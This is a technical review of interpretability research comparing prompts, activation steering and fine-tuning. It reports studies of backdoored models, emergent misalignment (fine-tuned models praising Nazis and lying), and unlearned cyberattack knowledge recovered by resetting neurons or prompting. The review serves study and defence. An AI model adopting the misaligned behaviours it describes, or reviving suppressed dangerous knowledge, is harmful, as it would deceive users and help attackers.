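Geert Heyman and Frederik Vandeputte, in *Steer Like the LLM*, examined prompts token by token. They let a model write a response under a steering prompt, then ran that same response through the model again without the prompt. For the i-th token of the response, the prompt's effect at a given layer is

Δᵢ = hᵢ(with prompt) − hᵢ(without prompt)

A prompt changes the activation at each token i by a vector Δᵢ, so its effect is equivalent to activation steering in which the network computes a separate vector for each token. Ordinary steering adds the same vector αv at every token, so it can reproduce a prompt's effect only if all the Δᵢ have the same direction and length.

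When researchers prompted Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, the prompt changed the model's activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. The effect was consistently larger at sentence boundaries and at points where the response could turn either towards flattery or away from it. It also varied by layer. Layers where the prompt had a broad effect alternated with layers where it had almost no effect beyond the first few tokens of the question.

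The researchers built this unevenness into a small add-on that imitates the prompt:

h ← h + αλ(h)z, where λ(h) = max(0, h·w + b)

The vectors z and w and the number b are learned. The direction z is fixed, but the activation determines how far to move along it. If b is −1, a token with h·w = 0.8 gets no steering, while one with h·w = 3 gets a coefficient of 2.

To train the add-on for a personality trait, the researchers combined 20 questions with five instructions that elicit the trait and sampled ten responses to each combination, 1,000 in all. Automatic judges removed responses that were incoherent or didn't show the trait, so the add-on learned only from cases where the prompt worked. Training minimized the squared difference between the activations it produced and those the prompt produced. An alternative version maximized the probability of the prompted response instead of matching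 activations.

The table gives average scores out of 100 for three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). Each method's strength was set so that its responses were as coherent as those produced by prompting. All the learned versions shown were trained to match activations.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
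| Learned vector, equal strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Learned vector, strength set by token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Learned vectors, equal strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Learned vectors, strength set by token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Setting the strength separately for each token clearly helped when steering a single layer. When every layer was steered, the advantage nearly vanished, and on the smallest model equal strength worked better. The researchers suggest that later layers redistribute the effect of equal steering. After they steered all tokens equally at layer 16, the pattern of changes at layer 26 began to resemble the one a prompt produces. Prompts change activations more at some tokens than at others, but effective steering doesn't always require this. Steering every layer with token-specific strength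 also beat prompting on AxBench, a benchmark that tests steering towards 500 concepts per model.

Formatting instructions were harder to imitate. For several types, training barely reduced the error, which suggests that no single direction per layer reproduces the effect of those prompts. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting satisfied 85.7% of the formatting instructions, compared with 71.9% for the best add-on.

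The wording of a prompt also affected the model's activations. From layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B onwards, the all-layer add-on reproduced the activations under a sycophancy prompt more closely than other instructions for the same trait did. So two phrasings of "flatter the user" produce measurably different internal changes, and developers cannot predict the difference from the wording.

### How the effect carries forward

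A steering prompt comes before the response but influences all of it. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, asked whether changing activations only at the start could also steer the response. They proved that, under certain conditions, changing one existing token's activation can give an attention head exactly the output it would have if a prompt token were added. The proof covers one head at one layer and holds the other activations fixed, so it doesn't conflict with the theorem that steered activations as a whole are almost surely different from those any prompt could produce. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, the match became less accurate as the prompt grew longer.

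The main experiments involved adding a difference-of-averages vector at the last token of the prompt, over the first five positions, or throughout the response. They used two sizes each of Qwen3 and OLMo 3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, expressing positive sentiment, being polite, and two ways of formatting the final answer to a mathematics problem. The experiments also covered a second steering method, which rotates the activation towards the vector.

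Steering at one or five positions often gave much of the control of continuous steering while preserving more of the model's accuracy on general questions or mathematics. Prompts worked well for controlling sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering worked better for refusals and plain-text answers. The researchers suspect that the models already tend to box their answers, so an instruction to write plain text has to overcome that tendency.

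In the formatting experiments, the steering ended before the model began to reason, yet the answer that followed the reasoning still came out in the steered format. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the brief steering may create a lasting internal state, or that it may change the first words, which then guide the rest. For example, a response that opens with "Sorry" is likely to continue as a refusal even if nothing else inside the model has changed. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. One test would be to give an unsteered model the steered model's reasoning and check whether its answer still comes out in the steered format.

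Heyman and Vandeputte used the same response in both runs, so the unprompted run already contained the flattering words that the prompt had produced. Once a reply has begun with a compliment, the model may continue to flatter without the instruction, and Δᵢ will then be small. The token-by-token measurements therefore capture the prompt's direct effect at each token but not its indirect effect through earlier words. That may be partly why the measured effect is concentrated at points where the response could go either way.

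### Prompts and steering as shifts in one belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put prompts and steering into a single formula. They treat the model as holding a degree of belief in a concept c, such as "I am playing a narcissist", against its opposite c′. Bayes' rule gives the odds after reading a prompt x:

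p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first factor on the right is the initial odds, and the second is the evidence in the prompt. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The researchers let examples supply evidence with diminishing returns and let steering shift the initial odds:

log odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and b is the log odds without steering or examples. The parameters a, b, γ and α are fitted to the model's behaviour (α is an exponent here, not the steering coefficient).

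Suppose b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Sixteen examples bring the log odds to −6 + 4 = −2, a probability of 12%. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds raises the probability to 50%, and steering that adds 4 raises it to 88%. Without steering, the model needs 36 examples to reach 50%. Near that point, a small change in the prompt or the steering can switch the behaviour abruptly.

The researchers tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers in the character of five personas, including a psychopath and a moral nihilist. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, its predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. Its predictions of how many examples would make the model adopt the persona had a correlation of 0.97. The formula fails when steering is very strong, and steering had no clear effect in some models. The formula describes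 average behaviour, and the tests covered only binary concepts and one way of computing the steering vector.

This is good evidence that prompts and steering can substitute for each other in producing a behaviour. It is weaker evidence that they act on the same latent variable, because the researchers infer the belief from the probability of the answer. Two separate variables that both raise the probability of "yes" could add up in the same way. The formula also describes only one concept at a time, so it can't be used to tell whether 36 narcissistic answers have also made the model ruder or less truthful.

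### Which variables a prompt moves

In at least one case, prompts changed a behaviour with little change in the variable that steering acts on. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) found a direction that controls one component of empathy in a model's replies. In Llama and Mistral models, steering along this direction moved the activations and the empathy score together, but persona prompts often changed the score with little movement along the direction. A cynical persona lowered the score by as much as 0.74, while the largest shift along the direction under any persona was 0.055. The model was writing less empathetic text through some other mechanism that the developer had not chosen or measured.

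A prompt can also directly ask a model to change its internal representations. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) reports that models represented a concept more strongly when told to think about it. Telling them not to think about it lowered the representation only to its level when nobody had mentioned the concept. If flattery behaves the same way, "do not flatter the user" may undo the effect of mentioning flattery without pushing its representation below the usual level. Steering with a negative coefficient can push it below that level.

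Neurofeedback experiments come closest to using a prompt to target one internal variable. Researchers show a model sentences with scores computed from its own activations, without revealing the scoring rule, and then ask it to produce a high or low score. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) reported that models could do this for a limited set of activation directions. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) argues that simpler mechanisms could explain these results, since a model that writes freely can imitate the high-scoring sentences. When the sentence was fixed so that only the activations could differ, three of ten models showed small but significant control. Prompts can change many internal variables, but asking a model to change a particular one has so far worked poorly.

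Even when a prompt shifts activations along a known direction, the shift may not cause the behaviour. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), earlier work on persona vectors showed that activations at the end of a prompt predict how strongly a trait will appear in the response, but prediction alone doesn't establish causation. The shift could also be a by-product of overlap between directions. If the warmth and sycophancy directions have a cosine of 0.3, a prompt that moves activations 10 units along warmth alone will also register as a shift of 3 units along sycophancy. *Many Are My Names* (2026) corrects for this when it steers individual features, by subtracting the shift that random directions with the same overlap produce.

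A more direct test is to keep the prompt, cancel the shift along the one direction, and check whether the behaviour disappears. If it does, the behaviour depends on that shift. But *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) points out that changing an answer doesn't show what the edited activation represents to the rest of the network. If a direction represents "the user's claim is false", then editing it should also change the model's response to a request for a correction, or for the next step of a calculation that depends on the claim.

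## What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, whereas a prompt leaves them unchanged, so deleting the prompt returns the model to its earlier state. After training a model to stop some behaviour, a developer can't tell from its answers whether the variable behind that behaviour is gone, so researchers compare the inside of the model before and after training. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes three things that training might do to an unwanted ability. It might delete the ability, add a small transformation on top of it, or strengthen a different ability that takes its place.

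### Findings from 2023 and 2024

Jain and colleagues used very small models so that they would know which abilities the models had before fine-tuning. In their main experiment, they trained a transformer to count how often a given letter (a, b or c) occurred in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only b. In one version of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one.

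When b had been rare in pretraining, the model took this shortcut and failed on strings without the pattern. As in the earlier two-variable example, the data did not separate the two counts. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's but lowered its accuracy on the new task. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could still read the number of a's from the fine-tuned model. The researchers call the thin part that fine-tuning added a "wrapper".

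The researchers also retrained the fine-tuned models on the old task, counting a, to see how quickly the ability returned. If pretraining had included plenty of b's, the models could count a again within 100 to 1,000 steps. If b had been rare, they needed about 3,000 steps, not many fewer than the 4,500 needed by a model that had only ever learned to count b.

A second experiment used small models that write children's stories. The researchers fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Before this retraining, one fine-tuned model wrote twists in 12% of its stories, as did a control model whose pretraining data had contained no twists. After 30 steps of retraining, the fine-tuned model wrote them in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so the samples were probably small. Another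 fine-tuned model still wrote twists in 69% of its stories before any retraining, so fine-tuning had hardly suppressed the behaviour in that model.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied preference training in GPT-2 medium, a real but early language model. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. With the same symbols as for RLHF, its loss for one pair is

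L = −log σ(β log [π(y⁺ | x) / ρ(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / ρ(y⁻ | x)])

The loss falls when training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one, compared with the starting model ρ. Like the RLHF reward, the loss contains only probabilities of text.

To see what DPO did inside the network, the researchers broke each MLP layer down into its neurons:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = f(x·kᵢ)

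Here x is the activation entering the layer and f is a fixed nonlinear function. Neuron i fires strongly when x points along its key vector kᵢ, and then adds its value vector vᵢ to the residual stream. The researchers trained a probe to recognize toxic online comments and selected the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe's.

DPO lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights barely changed: every parameter vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, and the toxic value vectors were still there. But many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a fairly consistent shift in the activations that reached the toxic neurons. This shift moved the activations away from the toxic key vectors, so those neurons fired less. Multiplying just seven of the key vectors by ten brought the toxicity score back up to 0.458.

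So preference training had produced something that resembles a steering vector, spread over many layers. Ordinary steering did nearly as well: subtracting the probe's direction at the last layer reduced toxicity to 0.245, with about the same loss in the model's ability to predict normal text. However, the result may have been tidier than usual because the toxic examples came from GPT-2 itself, with its activations pushed towards toxicity by the same probe. Training on insults written by people might have produced a messier solution.

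The third early study, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), found neither a wrapper nor a bypass. It compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions on a memory task. The model reads that the apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q, and so on for seven boxes, and then has to complete "Box F contains the". The researchers replaced the outputs along one path through the network with outputs from a scrambled version of the problem, and recorded how far the probability of the right answer fell. This identified 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that do the task. Some pass along the position of the right object, and the last group uses that position to fetch the object.

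They then replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages, in each of the four models:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with Llama's 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, small add-on weights | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 |

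Fine-tuning amplified a mechanism that Llama-7B already had. The heads that performed the task before fine-tuning still did most of it afterwards. The two arithmetic models also used more heads, about 175 in all, which performed the same functions. When the researchers copied the outputs of the fetching heads from an arithmetic model into Llama-7B, Llama's accuracy rose to the level of the fine-tuned model.

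These models were fine-tuned on arithmetic problems, not on keeping track of boxes, but a mechanism for retrieving objects improved as a side effect. The side effect was welcome here, but it still means the training wasn't selective. Prakash and colleagues caution that they studied one task and three fine-tuned models, which isn't enough to establish that fine-tuning typically works this way.

### Traces on unrelated text

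If fine-tuning changes a model selectively, the change should appear only on text related to the training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* by giving unrelated text to 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the models had learned a set of false facts from synthetic documents. Others had been trained to give bad advice in one field (which can lead to emergent misalignment), to hide a word in a guessing game, or to express a love of cats, the last by training only on sequences of numbers.

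The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and took the difference in activations at a middle layer:

δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

They averaged δ over the samples, separately for each of the first five tokens. The averages clearly identified the subject of the training. They should have contained little about it if training had changed only what the model does with relevant text. When a method for translating vectors into words was applied to the averages, 20% to 80% of the resulting words were relevant to the training data, depending on the kind of model. Adding the averages to the model as steering vectors made it write text similar to its training data, even in reply to unrelated requests. When the researchers asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered reply mentioned "a cozy cat coffee".

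The researchers then gave this information to an AI agent and asked it what each model had been trained to do. It identified the general aim for 91% of the models. The best agent without the information could send each model up to 50 prompts and identified the aim for 39%. Fine-tuning had therefore left a side effect inside the models that was hard to notice in their answers.

Minder and colleagues explain the traces as overfitting. If every training example is about baking cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time, without being penalized on any example. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's value. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested. On ordinary text, it improved predictions in two of the three, as expected if the shift had been interfering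 there. The third model's activations had changed so much that replacing almost any part of them made predictions somewhat worse.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data reduced the problem. Adding one part unrelated text to ten parts fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably, and with equal parts the agents could no longer reliably work out the aim of the training. But the mixture also made the smallest Llama model learn fewer of the intended false facts. Better data can therefore make fine-tuning more selective, but it sometimes also weakens the intended change.

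### Comparing models neuron by neuron

An average difference in activations shows that something has shifted but not which parts of the network are responsible. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original.

Such a comparison is informative only if single neurons have a readable function, which many researchers had doubted because one neuron often fires on unrelated inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), the same researchers looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and for the author of a Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases.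 Neurons added two unrelated concepts in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also supports the approach, finding that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do.

The first case study in Part 2 covers models deliberately given backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger), emergent misalignment, or preferences learned from unrelated data. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pretraining. This extends the box-tracking result to less benign training and to much smaller units than groups of attention heads. The comparison also helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours from the weights. Reuse may be one reason fine-tuning has side effects, since a neuron strengthened for one purpose can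 still fire in all the other contexts where it fired before.

The second case study is about unlearning, training intended to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models trained with various methods to forget material on cyberattacks, and found that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the details in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). On a test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, some of the models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters A to D and compared the probabilities that the models gave to the text of each answer. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

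According to the same report, the methods hide knowledge in two main ways. Some work like a backdoor, with text about cybersecurity as the trigger that disrupts the model's computation. The methods that look most successful on the ordinary test belong to this group. Others let the model compute the answer but suppress it in the last layers. They do this by amplifying neurons that are active on all text to between 3 and 50 times their usual strength, or several hundred times in one case.

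Interventions gave stronger evidence than the rankings, since a right answer could also rank first because its wording is more plausible. Two of the unlearning methods had shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions along a single direction. Removing this shift raised the share of right answers in first place from 32–47% to 72–84%. In a few other models, resetting dozens of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought back some of the suppressed answers. The nine models that failed the ranking test may have lost the knowledge, or they may still contain it in a form the test doesn't detect.

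Experiments based only on a model's outputs support the same conclusion. In the Microsoft Research study *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) changed the questions and used strategic prompts to test models that had passed standard tests of forgetting. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that facts were recovered in up to 84.3% of tests. Recovery by prompting proves that the facts survived, but it can't show which part of the network was suppressing them.

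### From small open models to larger ones

Most of these results come from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose weights outside researchers can't examine. Jain and colleagues' counting networks are toy models, GPT-2 medium dates from 2019, and even the largest model in the study of activation traces has 32 billion parameters.

Larger models are harder to compare neuron by neuron, but researchers dispute how much harder. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, that number rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, although the share of neurons fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay's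 working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if that is right, somebody would still have to compare the neurons before and after training.

The kind of training may matter more than the size of the model. For most of the models Minder and colleagues tested, the choice of model had no clear effect on the agent's performance. But they found few or no traces of broad chat training, which covers many topics and aims. They conclude that researchers should not treat narrowly fine-tuned models as realistic stand-ins for ordinary chat models. By the same reasoning, the results should apply better to a company that fine-tunes a large model on its own narrow data than to the developer that trained the model for general use.

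Claims about how often something happens are the hardest to generalize. Two or three studies of small models can't establish that preference training usually bypasses a variable, or that most fine-tuning reuses old functions. Reuse probably becomes more common with scale, because larger models have more existing abilities for training to draw on, but none of these studies tests that. One clear example is enough to show that a model can behave as intended on its training data while keeping the variable its developer wanted to remove, and the studies supply several. This claim doesn't depend on model size, because the loss formulas contain only the model's outputs.

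### The same output from three different changes

A small model makes clear why the difference matters. Suppose that a model's tendency to flatter is

y = h − s − p

where h is the strength of its flattery variable, s is a fixed offset, and p is the strength of a competing variable, frankness. At first h is 3 and the other two are 0, so y is 3. Training is supposed to bring y down to 0. It can do so by removing the flattery variable, by learning an offset of 3 that bypasses it, or by amplifying frankness to 3. All three give the same answers on the training prompts and so have the same loss. They come apart on new prompts:

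| What training did | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that adds 2 to flattery | Prompt that switches off frankness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed flattery, so that h stays at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bypassed it with an offset | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Amplified frankness | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Training on prompts like those in the last two columns would favour removal, or at least a change that produces the same behaviour. Without such prompts, a method can do well on the expected kind of question by hiding what it was supposed to erase, as happened in the unlearned models.

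Training settings outside the loss formula, such as the learning rate, also affect what fine-tuning changes. In the counting experiments, fine-tuning at one hundredth of the pretraining learning rate left the old ability easy to read from the activations. At a rate ten times higher, the ability became harder to read in models that had seldom seen the letter b in pretraining. Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO's changes were small and spread over many layers, while the wrappers sat in a few neurons, because DPO compares the model with its starting version. But this comparison, like the KL penalty, doesn't directly limit internal changes, and brief training or small steps could just as well have kept the weights close to their starting values. Training the same model with several values of β and several learning rates, then comparing the results neuron by neuron, could test these explanations.

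Developers should sometimes prefer a bypass to removal. A chatbot that helps moderate a forum, for example, has to recognize insults that it must not write, so it needs a bypass that leaves its representation of toxicity intact. For instructions on breaking into computer networks, a developer would want the knowledge removed, particularly since later fine-tuning, even for a harmless purpose, can undo shallow safety training.

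## Experiments in which narrow training data has broad effects

Comparing a model before and after training can show what changed, but not which part of the training data caused it. To find the cause, experimenters train copies of one model on data sets that differ in a single respect. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to programming. They named this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

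### Insecure code and its controls

The training data consisted of 6,000 programming requests, each with a reply that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the replies didn't mention the flaws. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control data sets from the original study. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Models trained on either control gave no broadly misaligned answers, so neither programming data nor insecure code is enough to produce the effect. In the harmful data set, unlike both controls, the assistant gives flawed code to someone who doesn't expect it.

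The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, cites 20% on eight questions that the researchers picked after seeing interesting answers to them, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is therefore the better measure of how broad the change was.

Dubiński and colleagues later trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching control's data and again found almost no misalignment on the ordinary questions. When they added a note about preparing class materials to the same questions, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers either way, and GPT-4o showed very little of the effect. At least in GPT-4.1, then, the innocent framing limited where the harmful behaviour appeared but did not prevent the model from learning it.

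Replications suggest that insecure code has this effect mainly in very large models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve open models showed it in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. They measured the difference between a model trained on insecure code and one trained on secure code, which excludes the general loss of safety that Qi and colleagues found in 2023 even after harmless fine-tuning. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell after insecure-code training in all four model families tested, two from OpenAI and two open ones with over 200 billion parameters. In Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model, the teaching data produced slightly more misaligned answers than the insecure code did, the reverse of the original result.

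Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, note that Turner, Soligo and colleagues could consistently produce emergent misalignment in models with as few as half a billion parameters by training them on data sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports.

### The search for a shared variable

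Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to eight kinds of advice, from health to car maintenance, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). For each kind, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers never did. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

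The researchers got the same result when they used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and gives the model no malicious text to copy, so the broad effect must come largely from the model itself. They suggest that the training draws on a representation the model already has.

The researchers looked for that representation using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose. Then they steered with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly produced misalignment in the original model and also suppressed it in the fine-tuned ones. The strongest of the ten, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally dubious characters and to prompts that try to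 get around a model's safety training by giving it a persona. In their experiments, the increase in this feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

This suggests how narrow training could have broad effects. A character who gives bad advice makes the bad advice in the training data more probable, so strengthening that character lowers the loss. It also strengthens the character's opinions about crime and world domination. But one character doesn't explain all the effects. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature led to factual errors. Different training sets raised different mixtures of the ten features, and no model's pattern of bad behaviour matched any single feature.

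Soligo, Turner and colleagues proposed that misaligned models share a single direction in their activations. They computed each model's direction as a difference between average activations, and found that the directions of models trained on different data mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that this holds in general. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.3%.

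Two directions can share a component and still have a low cosine, because each is a difference of averages and contains everything that training changed, including a tendency to write code. For example, if they share a component of length 1 and each has a separate component of length 3, their cosine is 0.1. The increase to 15.3% is harder to reconcile with a shared direction.

Li and colleagues used a different predictor, the distance of each test question from the centre of the training data in the original model's activation space. Nearer questions drew more evil answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. When the same models were instructed to be evil, they showed no such consistent pattern. The effects of fine-tuning therefore fade with distance from the training data, rather than making the model play a villain everywhere,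 but they fade far too slowly for a developer who wants to change only the medical answers.

Nadaf's results suggest that a shared structure exists before fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-14B, he compared activations on identical text after describing the speaker as either reckless or careful. He extracted a four-dimensional subspace from each of four fields, including code. The average overlap between the subspaces was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random subspaces would score 0.0008. Adding this structure to the model without any fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45% of the time. Nadaf tested only one model, but his evidence includes the code data for which Li and colleagues found a separate direction in other models.

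### Why the broad solution may be easier to learn

A model trained only on bad medical advice could fit its data by giving bad advice only about medicine. Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared this narrow solution with the broad one, in which the model becomes misaligned in general. According to a summary by Kaczér and colleagues, the broad solution is more stable and needs a smaller change to the weights, measured by its norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). A KL penalty could keep the misalignment narrow, but the misalignment spread after a little more training without the penalty.

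A small example shows why the norms might differ. Suppose the model has one variable for giving bad advice on any subject and another that is active on every question outside medicine. The broad solution changes one weight by 1, so its norm is 1. The narrow solution also has to change the second weight by −1 to cancel the bad advice elsewhere, so its norm is √2, or about 1.41. The medical examples don't require this second change. But if the model already had a variable for bad medical advice, the narrow solution's norm would be no larger than the broad one's. The measured difference is therefore partly evidence about which variables a model has before fine-tuning.

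Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning rate during training to try to limit the effects of fine-tuning more narrowly to the training domain. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, but found no run that learned the data equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose as the training loss fell.

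Schreiber and Goldstein are more optimistic about stopping training early. They saved each model every five steps and found that misalignment appeared after the model had learned most of the coding task. The last checkpoint without significant misalignment had, on average, 93% of the final model's skill at writing insecure code. They couldn't save checkpoints for GPT-4o, but using a much lower learning rate reduced its misalignment by about three quarters and kept 98% of the skill.

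These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a small rise in misalignment can fall short of statistical significance and a model can master a task well before its loss stops falling. Together, the findings suggest that fine-tuning becomes less selective the longer it runs, and that a developer who needs the last few points of performance may have to accept some changes in behavior outside the task.

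### Persona vectors and shifts along them

Sparse autoencoders are expensive, and someone has to interpret their features. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which start from a trait a developer can name, such as evil, sycophancy or hallucination. The vector, e, is the difference of averages described earlier, here taken between answers to the same questions under system prompts that elicit the trait and under prompts that suppress it. Kaczér and colleagues add that an automatic judge first discards answers in which the prompts didn't work, and that the averages cover every token of an answer. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the final vector comes from the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

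Researchers can then measure how far fine-tuning has moved a model along the trait:

shift = (mean h after training − mean h before training) · e / ‖e‖

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between this shift and how much the model expressed the trait. Training data can strengthen a trait without visibly showing it. For example, fine-tuning on mathematics problems with invalid solutions made models more evil. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed projecting training data onto the vectors before fine-tuning, to flag suspicious data sets that a human reader might approve.

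As with the shifts that prompts produce, the correlation makes this a useful warning but doesn't establish causation.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is an extreme case of training data having an effect that readers can't see in the data. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to owls, they fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers. The student came to prefer owls too. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student started as the same model.

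*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains this with two vectors, both averaged over number prompts. v(teacher) is the shift that the owl prompt causes in the teacher's activations compared with a neutral prompt. v(student) is the shift that fine-tuning causes in the student's activations under the neutral prompt. During training, v(student) came to point in nearly the same direction as v(teacher). When students were trained on numbers from a teacher without the owl prompt, the cosine similarity between the two vectors stayed at about 0.1.

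Removing v(teacher) from the teacher's activations while leaving the prompt in place produced numbers that transmitted almost none of the trait. Steering the teacher with the vector instead of the prompt produced numbers that transmitted the trait. In the trained student, restoring the original model's component along v(student) removed over half of the preference. So one direction accounts for much of the effect, but not all of it.

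Numbers can carry the trait because a steering vector changes the probabilities of all tokens, including digits, in ways specific to that model. Each example pushes the student slightly towards the vector. Suppose each example moves the student 0.01 in that direction and 1 in a random direction. Over 10,000 examples, the movement towards the vector adds up to 100. The random movement also adds up to a length of about 100, but it is spread over thousands of directions, so it contributes little to any one. This account also explains why the trait seldom passes between different models, since another model would have a different vector.

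Blank and colleagues could predict which traits would transfer through subliminal learning from how well steering evoked them. For 16 animals, the success rates of the two methods correlated at 0.75. Four animals that steering couldn't evoke at all didn't transfer.

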